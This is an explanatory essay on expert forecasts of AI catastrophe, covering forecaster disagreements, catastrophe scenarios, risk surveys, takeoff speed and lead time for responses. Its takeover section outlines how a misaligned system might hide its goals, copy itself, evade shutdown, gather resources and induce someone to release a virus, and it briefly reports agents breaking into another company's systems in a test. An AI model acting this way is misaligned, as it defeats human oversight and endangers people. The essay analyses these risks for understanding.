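| What happens by 2030 | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no | Sceptics, if yes | Sceptics, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| At least two major powers declare war on each other for a year or more | 40% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
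| Most people who have studied it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 24% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to kill everyone will exist by 2100 | 25% | 25% | 0.75% | 0.19% |

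The groups did have different expectations for the near future. The median concerned participant gave the testers' finding a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%. Of all the questions, this one was the best at bringing the groups together, but learning the answer would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents.

In one such pair, the sceptic started at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%. If testers found these abilities, the two would move further apart, to 0.22% and 30.5%. If testers found nothing, the two would move closer together, to 0.196% and 19.4%. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the concerned participant lowering their estimate after several years in which testers find nothing.

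Some popular topics were almost irrelevant to people's estimates. The median person in each group wouldn't change their estimate at all if American economic growth averaged at least 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required developers to test AI systems before releasing them.

A series of surprises might have a larger effect than any single answer, but the study didn't cover combinations. The sceptics' low starting point also limits how likely they can consider a large increase in their estimates. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to rising to 1%, because that alone would put their average above 0.1%. Still, the finding fits what happened later. Superforecasters' estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2100 hardly changed between 2022 and mid-2026, even though AI advanced faster than they had predicted.

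### Theory, precedent and timing

A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's median estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, but wouldn't change the sceptics' median. The sceptics would instead respond to demonstrations, and a finding that AI systems could copy themselves and evade shutdown would raise their median tenfold. Rosenberg and colleagues also found in the discussions that the concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future.

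The groups also started from different precedents. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes extinction within a lifetime unlikely. The concerned group noted that many large mammals died out when humans reached new continents, and asked why humans would do better against something more intelligent than themselves. Both precedents are real, but neither is obviously the right one for AI.

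People with the same information can estimate a risk very differently if their standards of proof differ. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, the Georgetown brief on alternatives to probabilities, gives the example of a die with a star on one side, nothing on two others, and three sides that nobody has seen. Someone who counts only the known star would put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, while someone who counts every side that could have one would put it at 4/6. Much about AI is also unknown. A sceptic who waits for demonstrations is a little like the first person, and a safety researcher who takes untested possibilities seriously is a little like the second.

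Both groups thought AI would probably surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%. The groups disagreed about when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median estimate of the chance of a severe outcome from AI was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. Severe outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. The organisers had both extended the period and widened the outcome, so it isn't clear which change did more to narrow the gap. Even so, most of these sceptics can't think that advanced AI is harmless. Several said that even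 a 1% risk of catastrophe would be far too high.

Most of the gap in estimates for 2100 therefore seems to come from experts' different views of how quickly highly capable AI would become uncontrollable, and those views depend heavily on how much they trust theory. Part of the disagreement is about whether AI will remain a tool or become an agent, because an AI that remains a tool never takes control of anything. But Field didn't ask for probabilities, so nobody can say how much of the gap this explains. The effect of different standards of proof is no easier to measure, and the evidence that they matter comes mainly from 22 people the organisers chose because they disagreed.

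It is also unclear why equally thoughtful people trust theory to such different degrees. For both groups, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This may be sensible, since a respected colleague who changes position has probably seen new evidence, or it may reflect group loyalty. Rosenberg and colleagues think the first explanation is more likely but couldn't distinguish between the two.

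## What experts think a catastrophe would look like

In the 2023 debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI, both sides said one of the sceptics' best arguments was that many things would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Those things depend on how the catastrophe happens. Grey and Segerie describe three possible causes: people may use AI to do harm, a system may pursue goals nobody wanted, or harm may build up unintentionally from the way AI fits into economies and governments. They add that competition and carelessness make all three more likely.

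Most experts' descriptions of an AI catastrophe fall into five types: takeover by an AI system, deliberate misuse, war, permanent rule by a small group, and a gradual loss of human influence. Only the first closely resembles films in which machines rule people.

### Takeover by an AI system

A takeover starts with a system that has learned a goal its developers didn't intend and hides that goal while they can still correct it. The system then has to escape their control, for example by copying itself to other computers, and gather money, computing power and human helpers. Finally, it needs a way to kill people or make their resistance useless.

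In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, people who expect an AI catastrophe described how the last step would work. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, said a much smarter system could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus, since researchers already ask AI which laboratory experiments to run. Nate Soares thought an automated laboratory might make the human helper unnecessary. He also described a scenario in which people build robots that can run the energy supply and the factories that make more robots. The AI would then no longer need people, and they could no longer count on being able to switch it off.

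Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that AI could create a catastrophic virus. Making a virus takes many steps in the right order and at the right temperature, and a single mistake ruins the result. The robots imagined in some scenarios don't exist yet, and Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling humanoid ones. Heidy Khlaaf points out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB drive.

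These are good reasons to doubt that any current system could take over, but they are weaker against a much more capable one. Stuxnet did get in, and a persuasive system might find someone to carry a USB drive. Soares answers that a sufficiently advanced system wouldn't need existing weapons, because it would come up with methods people haven't imagined. That may be true, but it makes the claim almost impossible to check, and Xing calls this kind of argument "handwaving".

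AI authors seem to find the start of this route more plausible than the rest. Stuart Russell has warned that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In the journal version of the 2023 ESPAI results, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that 54% of those asked called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Respondents also judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven safety-related traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance.

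### Deliberate misuse

In cases of misuse, AI does what its user wants. Experts worry most about biological attacks. For such an attack to become a catastrophe, the attacker would have to want mass death, get help from an AI model despite its safeguards, obtain materials, produce a working pathogen and release it. The disease would then have to spread faster than governments could contain it.

AI would help attackers mainly by providing expertise. Grey and Segerie argue that a single motivated person might accomplish what used to require a team of specialists and a lot of money. If so, many more people could attempt an attack, even if no more people wanted to.

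Xing replies that plans for chemical weapons are freely available online, yet attacks with such weapons are rare. He credits laws, policing and control over supplies. If attackers don't lack knowledge, giving them more should make little difference. But written plans are much less useful than an expert who can explain why an experiment failed. Xing also argues that biology is difficult in practice, which suggests that this kind of help could matter a lot. Attackers would still have to get past controls on materials, so the danger depends on both the models and how well those controls work.

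Misuse of AI would not easily cause human extinction. Few attackers want to kill everyone, themselves included, and a pathogen would have to reach even the most isolated populations. Someone can therefore consider misuse the most urgent danger from AI, because it could kill millions, and still think it very unlikely to end humanity.

### War driven by competition

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain how rivalry between the United States and China could end in war. Some people believe the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world. If both governments act on that belief, they will hurry to automate their armed forces, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear power falling behind might even let AI decide when to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating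 that decision. Several countries have given assurances that seem to rule this out, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit.

Each side would also find it hard to judge the other's strength, because AI capability can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles. Both countries could therefore enter a war expecting to win. Or one might fear that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or stop all its missiles, which would give it a reason to strike before that happened.

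James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that countermeasures could defeat such technologies even if a superintelligence designed them. Others think spying would soon end any lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that even a mistaken fear can make a government quick to attack. This seems right, because a leader in a crisis has to act on an estimate of the danger, which may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues also acknowledge that AI could make war less likely by reducing misunderstandings and helping to monitor arms control agreements.

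Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who works on nuclear risk, says that AI amplifies the danger of nuclear war but that the physical danger still comes from the weapons. A nuclear war could kill much of humanity without killing everyone, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought it much less likely than AI to cause extinction. The larger existential danger from a race may be indirect. Rendall and colleagues warn that governments racing each other will cut corners on safety, making an AI takeover more likely.

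### Permanent rule by a small group

A small group could take power permanently only if its AI obeyed it. A government, company or faction would first have to get far ahead of everyone else in AI and keep its best systems to itself. It could use them to defeat or outspend its rivals, and then to replace the soldiers, police and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed. A ruler with obedient machines could not be brought down, as past dictators have been, by troops refusing to shoot.

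A group trying to seize power with AI would have to keep its lead long enough to use it. If competitors can steal the technology or catch up within months, no group gets a monopoly. The group would also have to stay united and be right to trust its own AI. The hardest claim to establish is that its rule would be permanent. No dictatorship has yet lasted forever, but all of them depended on human subordinates, whom AI might replace, so history is a limited guide.

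People who work on existential risk have become more interested in the possibility that people will use AI to take over. In the February 2026 summit survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted their community to put more effort into preventing this. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards putting less effort into preventing takeover by misaligned AI. They were judging where extra effort would help most, so some may think misaligned AI is the greater danger but already gets enough attention. Several widely read memos at the summit had also argued for making human takeovers a priority.

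### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a route with no attack and no plot in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. AI could remove these needs step by step:

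1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and those that refuse lose business to those that don't.
2. Governments get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from wages. They also use AI for administration and defence, so they depend less on their citizens' cooperation.
3. AI produces more of what people read and watch, and gives more of the advice they follow.
4. Strikes, boycotts and eventually votes lose their force, which leaves people without the means to reverse the earlier steps.

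The steps can reinforce one another. For example, companies that have grown rich from AI can lobby for laws that speed up automation. Each decision may be sensible for whoever makes it, and the AI systems may never disobey anyone. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the Los Angeles Times that people already delegate "life-or-death decisions like who to kill in a war".

One objection is that people's rights don't depend only on their economic usefulness. Rich countries support pensioners and others who can't work, and voters could tax AI companies and share out the money. If AI systems follow instructions, governments could also order them to stop. These are reasonable points, but pensioners live in countries that still need most other adults to work, and an AI that follows instructions may follow its owner's rather than the public's. No society has ever had almost no use for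 human work, so we can't tell from precedent how much political power people would keep.

The argument also depends on AI becoming better and cheaper than people at nearly everything. If large areas of work still require humans, people will keep some of their bargaining power.

### How safety researchers divided the danger

Surveys have rarely asked experts to weigh these routes against each other. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett did so in August 2020, and published the results as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and then say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one:

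- a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world
- many AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence, and people die out or lose all control over the future
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence
- AI contributes to a war between humans that causes the catastrophe
- someone deliberately misuses AI.

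The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. These are shares of the total risk. A person who put the overall risk at 10% and attributed 12% of it to misuse would be giving misuse a 1.2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

Respondents disagreed strongly, even though the medians were similar. Nearly two-thirds of them gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios, yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents also weren't very sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

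The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the first three scenarios, in which AI systems with the wrong goals take over or displace people. Even these specialists in AI safety and governance therefore placed about half of the danger in other scenarios. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate of how likely a single system is to suddenly dominate. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warn that these respondents may only have come to think that other scenarios were more likely to happen first.

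The survey is now old, and it defined a catastrophe "due to AI" very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by making different decisions about AI. A nuclear war would count if a well-designed AI could have prevented it, although it isn't clear how many respondents read the question that way. The survey also had no separate option for permanent rule by a small group, so respondents worried about that had to choose misuse or "other".

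### What AI authors are most concerned about

In the 2023 ESPAI, 1,345 AI researchers rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. AI Impacts asked the question again in December 2024. The table shows the share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and the 2024 figures come from Portfolio.

| Scenario | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% | 83% |
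| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | Over 30% | 43% or 46% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals become powerful and reduce the human role in decisions | Over 30% | 43% or 46% |

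Far more respondents worried about what people might do with AI than about what AI systems might do by themselves. The slow loss of human influence also ranked low. Grace and colleagues ranked the eleven scenarios from 2023 by how many people chose "extreme". Automation leaving most people economically powerless came ninth, and AI systems with the wrong goals reducing the human role in decisions came tenth.

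Grace and colleagues point out that these ratings mix likelihood with severity, so they don't contradict the ESPAI's extinction figures. The share who were substantially concerned in December 2024 about AI with the wrong goals was also not much smaller than the 51% who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

Grace and colleagues cite another survey, from 2022. Of 327 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

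### The 24 risks in the Delphi study

The Delphi study of late 2025 compared many more kinds of harm. Its organisers took their list from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database of 1,725 risks from earlier publications, sorted into 24 types.

| Area | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; worse performance for some groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses in AI systems |
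| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared sense of reality |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Society and environment | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
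| AI system safety | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; multi-agent risks; harm to AI systems themselves |

Experts rated only the risks they knew well, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic, as did comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. One example was "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

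The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. All five are among the 18 risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. The first column of figures applies if organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks, and the second applies if they take practical, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigation |
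|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | At least 5% |

The average severity scores of these five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so their order means very little. Misalignment, the risk closest to an AI takeover, wasn't among them, although experts gave it a higher chance of catastrophe (about 17%) than false information. False information probably scored higher on average because experts were surer that it would do at least moderate harm. The top risk, dangerous capabilities, doesn't belong to a single route because it covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident.

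With mitigation, the estimate for misalignment fell to 9%, but five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Experts doubted that technical fixes would do much about concentrated power, because the companies that build AI are best placed to profit from it. The study didn't specify the mitigation measures, so each expert may have imagined different policies.

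All the experts could also choose, from the full list, the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared on 26.8% of these lists, more than any other risk, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. The result supports the view that many experts worry more about people misusing or monopolising AI than about AI acting alone, but it doesn't show a consensus, because nearly three-quarters of the lists left out even the most popular choice.

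### Why these figures are not extinction estimates

In the Delphi study, the estimated chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 was 21.5%, about 60 times the chance that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave for a catastrophe caused by AI by the same year. Most of that gap probably comes from the Delphi study's much lower threshold of $100 billion in losses, which is less than the damage Hurricane Katrina did in 2005. The organisers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when pilot testing showed that some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

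A catastrophe in the Delphi study does not have to be permanent. A financial crash that AI caused in 2028 could qualify even if the economy recovered by 2030.

Adding up the 24 percentages also wouldn't give the total risk from AI, because the categories overlap and one event could set off several others. An engineered virus, for example, could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* says the experts never estimated the chance that at least one of the catastrophes would happen.

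The experts may also have been more worried than others in their fields. They worked on AI risk, and some had put themselves forward. Of the 826 people known to have been invited directly or through colleagues, only 20% completed the survey. Any such bias affects the ranking less than the percentages, as long as specialists in different risks overestimate their own by similar amounts.

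## The argument that gradual progress leaves time to respond

Many experts who think AI could cause a catastrophe expect people to see the danger coming and deal with it. The AAAI panel of 2009 took some comfort from the steady pace of AI research, and others have since developed the idea into a fuller argument. It has four premises:

1. AI systems become more capable in steps, and no step is very large.
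2. Each step reveals faults while people can still survive the consequences.
3. People notice the faults and understand what they imply about more capable systems.
4. People can put a remedy in place before the next dangerous step.

If all four are true, people only need to learn from each generation of systems in time for the next one, rather than predict the distant future.

"Gradual" progress can mean progress that is continuous, with no sudden jumps, or progress that is slow, with each step taking a long time. The first two premises depend mainly on progress being continuous, while the fourth depends on it being slow compared with how quickly people respond. Not all supporters of the argument claim both.

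### The comparison with jet engines

Yann LeCun compares AI safety to aviation safety. In a 2024 podcast with Lex Fridman, he pointed out that a two-engine airliner can now fly safely halfway around the world. Engineers achieved this by refining the design over decades, without first discovering a general principle of jet safety, and LeCun expects AI to become safe in a similar way.

LeCun's comparison with jet engines supports the second premise well, because working machines reveal faults that nobody would have found on paper. It supports the fourth less well. Jet engines took decades to become so reliable, and even after a terrible crash, engineers could still investigate it and change the design. The comparison only works if AI failures also stay small enough for people to learn from them.

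### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton critics of extinction probabilities, base their version of the argument on how slowly organisations change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, the decision by a person or company to use them, and their spread through society. They accept that methods can improve suddenly, but argue that the later stages take longer because people have to change their habits, companies have to reorganise, and governments may have to change the law.

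Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. The gains came once factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of a similar delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now two years old, so they are a weak guide to how much people rely on AI today.

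Organisations tend to adopt AI most slowly where mistakes would be most serious. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most of these organisations used simple, decades-old statistical techniques.

One reason for such caution is that complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly "predicting" cases that doctors had already spotted. Use in hospitals revealed the fault while its effects were still limited.

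Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the fear that an AI system will pursue the wrong goal. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Nobody would give such a system more important work, because organisations expect a system to work reliably in less critical jobs first.

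Self-driving cars have followed this pattern. They took over two decades to develop because each round of improvement required careful testing on real roads, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero surpassed people at chess after only hours of practice against itself. One company, Cruise, deployed its cars aggressively, but regulators revoked its licence and it fell behind its more cautious competitor Waymo.

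In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They therefore think that how fast AI becomes more capable matters less than most people assume, even if AI starts to improve itself. The claim about deployment is the most questionable step in their argument, since OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test in summer 2026.

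Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that adoption could become so fast that regulators act too late, although they had seen no example of this in consequential tasks by 2025. They also acknowledge that some uses of AI may resemble social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm the products cause and regulators have been slow to act. In such cases the third premise fails, because people can't agree on what went wrong. Their analysis excludes military AI.

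Slow adoption also offers little protection against deliberate misuse. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise. For misuse, the paper relies on resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks, for example by screening orders for synthetic biological material and finding software flaws before criminals do. The argument from slow adoption therefore applies mainly to accidents and to AI systems with the wrong goals.

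### Fast but visible change

Paul Christiano's version of the argument claims that progress will be continuous, but not that it will be slow. His essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) is about how quickly AI will go from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Nick Bostrom had called this takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Christiano proposed calling it slow if the world's economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

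Even very fast growth counts as slow by this definition. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while the world economy now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double. Many of the takeoffs that Christiano calls slow would be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

Christiano expects continuous progress because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He argues that someone will therefore build a slightly worse form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone builds the full version. This weaker form would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as under full AGI. One of the essay's headings, which appears in a written discussion between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, is "Slower takeoff means faster progress". The heading means that if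 weaker systems are already powerful, the world starts to change sooner than it would if everything depended on one late breakthrough.

Christiano's argument is a good reason to accept the first premise, at least for technologies that many groups are trying to build. It also supports the third, because people could hardly overlook an economy growing by 19% a year. But it doesn't establish the fourth, and Christiano doesn't conclude that the risk is low.

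Tom Davidson, who has modelled this kind of takeoff in detail, estimated in 2023 that AI would take only about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points next to it.

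*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?* argues that in a continuous takeoff, AI would become a major feature of the world well before it surpassed people, bringing large economic and social changes before any danger of extinction. It concludes that a slow takeoff is probably more likely to end well than a sudden one, but isn't safer in every way.

### Releasing systems in stages

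AI companies have used the argument to justify how they release their products. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, so that it could look for misuse before releasing each larger version. When it released the largest, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued that releasing a series of increasingly capable systems gives people and governments time to understand what is happening and write suitable rules, and lets companies learn from their mistakes while the stakes are fairly low. He also argued against waiting, because if developers paused while computer chips kept getting cheaper and more plentiful, a later advance could use all that hardware at once and produce a much larger jump in capability.

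In this version of the argument, companies partly choose to make progress gradual. That makes it a more useful guide to action than a forecast, but each company controls only its own releases, so a careful company's small steps don't help much if a competitor takes a larger one. The policy also suits companies that want to sell products early, which is a reason to look for support from people with less to gain, though it doesn't prove the policy wrong.

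### Lead time and response time

Even if every fault gives a warning, the warning has to come early enough. Lead time is the time between the first warning that people recognise and the point at which a response would come too late. Response time is how long people need to investigate the problem, agree on a remedy and put it into effect. The argument works only if

lead time > response time.

The time to respond starts when people recognise a warning sign, rather than when it first appears. If a strange result goes unexplained for a year, people have a year less to respond.

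METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the length models could handle had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

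Suppose people recognise a warning in systems that can do tasks of a certain length, and the danger begins with systems that can do tasks *k* times as long. If task length doubles every *d* months, then

lead time = *d* × log<sub>2</sub> *k*.

For a factor of ten, the lead time is log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3 doublings. The table also shows the lead time for smaller and larger factors.

| Danger begins at | Doublings | Lead time, doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
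|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the task length | 1 | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 23 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 47 months | 27 months | 19 months |

The factor of ten is only illustrative. Nobody knows at what task length AI would become dangerous, or whether task length is a good measure of danger. Danger might depend on some other ability, such as deceiving testers, that improves at a different rate. The calculation still shows that the same warning gives less than half as much time to respond at the fastest of these rates as at the slowest.

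Response times vary even more. After the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators took about five weeks to approve new circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share whose price moves too sharply. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. A company can stop training a model almost immediately, as OpenAI did after one incident in 2026. A lead time of ten months would therefore be plenty for a company or regulator that already had the power to act and knew what to do, but too short for a government that first had to pass a law as complex as the AI Act.

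A response is more likely to come in time if people lengthen the lead time, for instance by noticing problems sooner or slowing the next step, or shorten the response time by preparing in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor are working on an early-warning system that would show when AI agents reach abilities with large real-world effects. They prefer preparation to limiting access to powerful models, because they think freely available models are only months behind the best ones. However, gaining a few months by limiting access could be very valuable if defences were nearly ready.

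### What AI authors expect after human-level machines

The ESPAI has asked AI authors how fast they expect things to move once high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists. Grace and colleagues report the same median answers in 2022 and 2023:

| Development | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress becomes dramatically faster | 20% | 80% |
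| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The 2016 answers were the same, except that the last figure was 50%. The median respondent therefore expected large changes within a few decades of HLMI but probably not within two years, much as Müller and Bostrom's respondents had.

AI Impacts also asked respondents about an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median answer was that the argument had an "even chance" of being broadly correct.

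These results give limited support to the view that there will be time to respond. The median respondent's 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years of HLMI is as large as the highest median the survey has found for the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment. A person could consistently think such a fast change unlikely and still believe it accounts for most of the danger. Weaker systems might also give warnings long before HLMI, but these questions don't cover that period.

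Most respondents thought progress was speeding up. In 2023, 60% said their own area of AI had advanced faster in the second half of their time working in it, while 17% said the first half.

The respondents were less hopeful about understanding what AI systems do. When Grace and colleagues asked whether users in 2028 would know the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices, 61% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". That is a problem for the third premise, since people may see a system misbehave without knowing whether a more capable one would do the same.

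Many respondents seem to assume there is time. More than half thought that getting an advanced system to do what people want, rather than exactly what they ask for, would be harder than most other problems in AI. Yet respondents didn't generally consider this problem more valuable to work on today than others. This makes sense if they expect to understand it better later, when there are more capable systems to study.

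### Whether current methods are enough

In a 2025 poll for AAAI's panel on the future of AI research, 76% of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most respondents to Field's survey didn't expect existing methods to produce it either.

Progress since the AAAI poll has been faster than that scepticism might suggest. METR's January 2026 table gives a task length of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. METR has since reduced its figures for recent models by up to 20%, but the increase is still more than fourfold. This doesn't prove the respondents wrong. Neither model was AGI, and developers had changed their training methods as well as using more computing power, so people can disagree about how much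 of the improvement came from scaling.

Whether the poll supports the idea that people have plenty of time depends on what would replace current methods. AGI will probably arrive later if it needs a new idea than if scaling alone is enough. But scaling produces fairly regular improvements that researchers can measure and extrapolate, while a new idea could come at any time and have unexpected effects. Someone who doubts current methods therefore has a reason to expect more time before AGI, but less reason to expect the last steps towards it to be small.

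### AI that speeds up AI research

The calculation of lead time assumes a constant doubling time. The doubling time would shrink if AI systems took over more of the work of improving AI, so that each generation helped build the next one faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether this feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself.

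Some researchers represent AI progress as a network in which each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. For example, one link might run from better models to faster research, and another from faster research back to better models. Links like these form a loop, and the loop's strength is the product of its elasticities.

Suppose models become 10% more capable for some reason outside the loop. If the strength of the loop is 0.5, this leads to a further gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains keep shrinking and add up to about 20%. If the strength is 1.2, the next gains are 12% and 14.4%, and they keep growing. In this simple case, progress keeps accelerating only if the strength of the loop is above 1.

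Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger. They also say AI might improve more at the narrow tests used in AI research than at other valuable work. In that case, progress could look very fast inside AI companies and much slower everywhere else.

The result only weakly supports the view that people still have time to respond. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the paper's nine authors describe their estimates as very loose and a first draft. The most uncertain link is how much improvements in models speed up the discovery of better algorithms. Shortages of data, computing power or time for experiments could end an acceleration, but they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid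 acceleration. They also want AI companies to publish more data on how much their models contribute to research, which would help outsiders notice an acceleration sooner.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models what could happen if AI took over much more of the work. It includes a second kind of feedback, in which higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning that growth in the model accelerates without limit. This is compatible with the earlier result, which is about how strong the feedback is now rather than in a much more automated future. Basil Halperin worked on both papers.

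Some people who follow AI closely expect more gradual progress. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, because adding AI agents and computing power to a problem also produces more repetition and waste. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes several other doubters, including Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who cites limits on data and computing power.

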